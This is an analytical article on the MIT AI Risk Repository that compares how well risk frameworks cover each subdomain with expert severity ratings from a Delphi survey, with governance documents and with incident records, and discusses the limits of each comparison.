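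The groups are small, so a single framework can change a group's share by four to six percentage points. Selection also affects the comparison by date, because every framework published after the April 2024 search reached the team through a suggestion, while most of the older ones came from the search or from citations. Repeating that search with the same terms and rules would give a fairer comparison of older and newer literature.

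## Which risks are under-covered, and by what standard

In the *Patterns* article, Slattery and colleagues suggest that future frameworks may need to cover AI welfare and multi-agent risks, because few existing ones do. The share of frameworks that cover a risk is only one possible standard, and others pick out different risks. A risk can also be under-covered because it has few entries, or because it gets little attention relative to the harm that experts expect from it. Coverage can also be compared with incident records, which show what has already gone wrong, and with law, which shows what governments have tried to regulate.

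### The smallest subdomains

Five subdomains appear in fewer than a quarter of frameworks. Four of them also have the fewest entries.

| Subdomain | Entries, Version 3 (estimate) | Share of entries, Version 4 | Share of frameworks, Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 3 | <1% | 3% |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 46 | 3% | 7% |
| 1.3 Worse performance for some groups | 16 | 1% | 16% |
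| 3.2 Damage to the information ecosystem | 18 | 1% | 16% |
| 6.4 Races between developers or states | 19 | 1% | 21% |

Slattery and colleagues give the shares in the supplement to their article, but not the number of entries in each subdomain, so the counts above are estimates from the rounded percentages for Version 3. The public database has the exact numbers. The 21% for races may be out of date, since the supplement's coverage table marks only 14 frameworks (19%) as covering them.

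These numbers are so small that a single document could change them. AI welfare appears only in a 2016 framework by Meek and colleagues and in the broad survey by Uuk and colleagues. None of the nine frameworks from the December 2025 update covers it. If the team added one framework with ten headings on AI welfare, the subdomain would have about 13 entries and its share would round to 1%, the same as the share for races.

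Worse performance for some groups probably has a low share because of how authors divide risks into categories. All twelve frameworks that cover it also have an entry on unfair discrimination. A chatbot that works badly in some languages belongs under worse performance, but many authors would include it in a general category such as "bias", which coders would probably assign to unfair discrimination.

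### Coverage per framework

The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 13 of the 72 usable frameworks in Version 4 cover more than half. Even the broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues, has no entries on AI welfare, damage to the information ecosystem, worse performance for some groups or the devaluation of human work.

The preprint's summary wrongly states that the framework by Gabriel and colleagues has the broadest coverage. The framework covers only 16 subdomains. Sixteen was the maximum in Version 1, so the sentence may be left over from that version.

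In 2024, press coverage of the launch claimed that even the best framework missed about 30% of the risks. The 30% refers to subdomains, because the broadest framework in Version 1 covered 16 of 23. To cover 70% of the entries, a framework would have had to supply about 540 of the 777, and the average was 18. A subdomain counts as covered if the framework has one entry on it, so the broadest framework may not deal with all 16 thoroughly.

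### Coverage relative to expected harm

Members of the repository's team have since asked experts to estimate likelihood and severity, which the database leaves out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

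The experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

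The next table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, along with their coverage in Version 4 of the repository.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 5% | 26% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 1% | 21% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 5% | 60% |
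| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4% | 41% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3% | 37% |

An average subdomain has about 4% of entries, so four of these five risks have a roughly average share. The fifth, races between developers or states ("competitive dynamics" in the study), has about 1%.

Part of this gap may exist because races cause harm through other risks. One expert on the panel described competitive dynamics as "upstream to many of the risks" in other domains. For example, a company in a race might release an unsafe model, which criminals then use for cyberattacks. Experts could count that harm under races, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, but a coder has to put each entry in only one subdomain.

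The experts also thought that pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from races by about ten percentage points, to 7%, one of the largest reductions. Saeri and colleagues can't tell whether the experts consider races easier to address or whether the estimate fell more because it started higher.

Damage to the information ecosystem may also be under-covered. Saeri's team also asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, and 21.6% chose this one, tying it with dangerous capabilities for fourth place. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of experts on average. Yet the subdomain accounts for only 1% of entries and appears in 16% of frameworks.

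The study's ratings are a poor guide to the importance of AI welfare. None of its ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems, and the experts found it difficult to adapt the human rights scale to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean it is unimportant. One expert gave a probability above 99.999% that this risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might far exceed that from all factory farming to date. With a probability that small and a harm that large, the expected harm depends almost entirely on guesses.

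### How far to trust the ratings

The order of the top five is not reliable. Their mean severities differ by at most 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the confidence interval for a catastrophe from races, 12.0% to 21.6%, overlaps those of the other four. The number of raters also varies. Opaque systems had 163, races had 68, and environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, had only 34.

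The definition of catastrophe may partly explain why so many risks passed 10%. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach the financial threshold within five years, and most people would consider that much less serious than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

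The panel may also be more worried than other experts. Some members nominated themselves, and everyone rated risks in their own field. About 79% of members came from Europe or North America. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although in one tournament an event counted only if it caused 800 million deaths.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary from the MIT AI Risk Repository, states in a headline that 18 risk domains "carry" a 10% or higher probability of catastrophe. The paper more carefully describes the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe.

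Finally, the panel overlaps with the people who wrote the frameworks. Many panel members are co-authors of the study, and the co-authors include Chin, Gipiškis, McLean, Sherman and Tse, who were each first author of at least one framework in the repository. The mismatch on races is therefore not simply a disagreement between framework authors and a separate group of experts, since the same person might consider races very dangerous and still give them only one line in a taxonomy.

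### Coverage relative to law and incidents

In an undated analysis, a team at the MIT AI Risk Repository used a large language model to rate about 1,000 laws, proposals and other governance documents against the 24 subdomains. The documents come from AGORA, a collection maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

- The largest numbers of documents cover security flaws and attacks, weak governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and opaque systems.
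- The smallest numbers cover AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in both frameworks and governance documents. Concentration of power and environmental harm appear in 41% and 38% of frameworks, more than weak governance (27%) or opaque systems (30%), but far fewer governance documents cover them. In the Delphi study's mitigation scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from each also stayed above 10%. Lawmakers may therefore be neglecting concentration of power more than its ordinary share of entries suggests.

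Most of the AGORA documents are in English and come from the US government, mainly at the federal level, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The language model also tended to overstate coverage when a document contained governance-related language, which may have inflated the measured coverage of weak governance. Existing competition law can restrain powerful AI companies even if it never mentions AI, so a collection of AI policy may understate what governments can do about concentration of power.

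Incident records suggest that fraud is under-covered. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies the repository's taxonomies to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. In an undated snapshot that includes incidents from 2025, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those reported in 2025. They account for 16% of entries in the repository.

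Fraud and manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents in that domain, or about 27% of all incidents, compared with 5% of entries. Pre-deployment risks look well covered in the same snapshot, with 13% of entries but only 2% of incidents.

But incidents are a poor standard for many other risks. Someone has to notice an event and report it, which is easier with a deepfake scam than with a gradual loss of jobs or concentration of power. The tracker's shares also count each incident once, regardless of the damage. Frameworks are partly meant to warn about harms that haven't happened yet, so a risk with few incidents may still deserve a place in them.

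### From a low share to neglect

Anyone who concludes that a risk is neglected because its share is low must assume that few framework authors discuss it, that frameworks are a fair sample of the work on AI risk, and that the risk deserves more attention than it gets.

A low share of entries is weak evidence that few authors discuss a risk, because it may only reflect short lists. The share of frameworks that include a risk is a better guide, and AI races are still uncommon by that measure. But it can also miss a risk that an author mentions only as part of another one.

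The assumption about a fair sample is harder to defend. The database excludes single-category documents, so a topic can have a specialist literature that barely appears in it. When Slattery and colleagues call for more attention to AI welfare, they cite *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) by Long and colleagues, which is not one of the 74 frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2016 model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and a 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues on cooperation between developers, neither of which is in the repository. These examples show that the count of frameworks isn't enough to determine whether researchers neglect a topic, though they don't show that either topic gets enough attention.

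The team also left out documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. Of the 20 most cited frameworks in the supplement, five still have a first author at an institution in mainland China or Hong Kong, but none has one in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The language rule could particularly affect coverage of the risk that AI performs worse for some groups. One of the standard examples is a model that works poorly in languages with little training data, and authors who write in those languages may be more likely to list the problem.

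Of the 74 documents, Slattery and colleagues count 13 about large language models and 10 about generative AI, while 27 don't define the type of AI. These counts don't support their claim that most frameworks focus on language models instead of newer concerns such as AI agents. A focus on language models therefore can't fully explain a lack of entries on agents.

Whether a risk deserves more attention depends on information the repository doesn't have. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* quotes Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, as wanting to notice if everyone focuses on one type of risk while overlooking others "of similar importance". Someone has to judge that importance separately. It also matters whether more work would help, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which measures would be effective or how much they would cost.

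Slattery and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits but still recommend that new frameworks include a broader range of risks and avoid repeating the most common ones. They argue that AI welfare deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. This argument is based on caution, so its strength doesn't depend on how many frameworks mention AI welfare.

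The AI Risk Repository also suggests that developers use its 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. Gaps in coverage matter for this purpose whether or not the missing risks are neglected. If a company takes its list of risks from one randomly chosen framework, there is about a five in six chance that the list will omit damage to the information ecosystem. A developer of a news app should probably add that risk, but a developer of invoicing software can leave it out.
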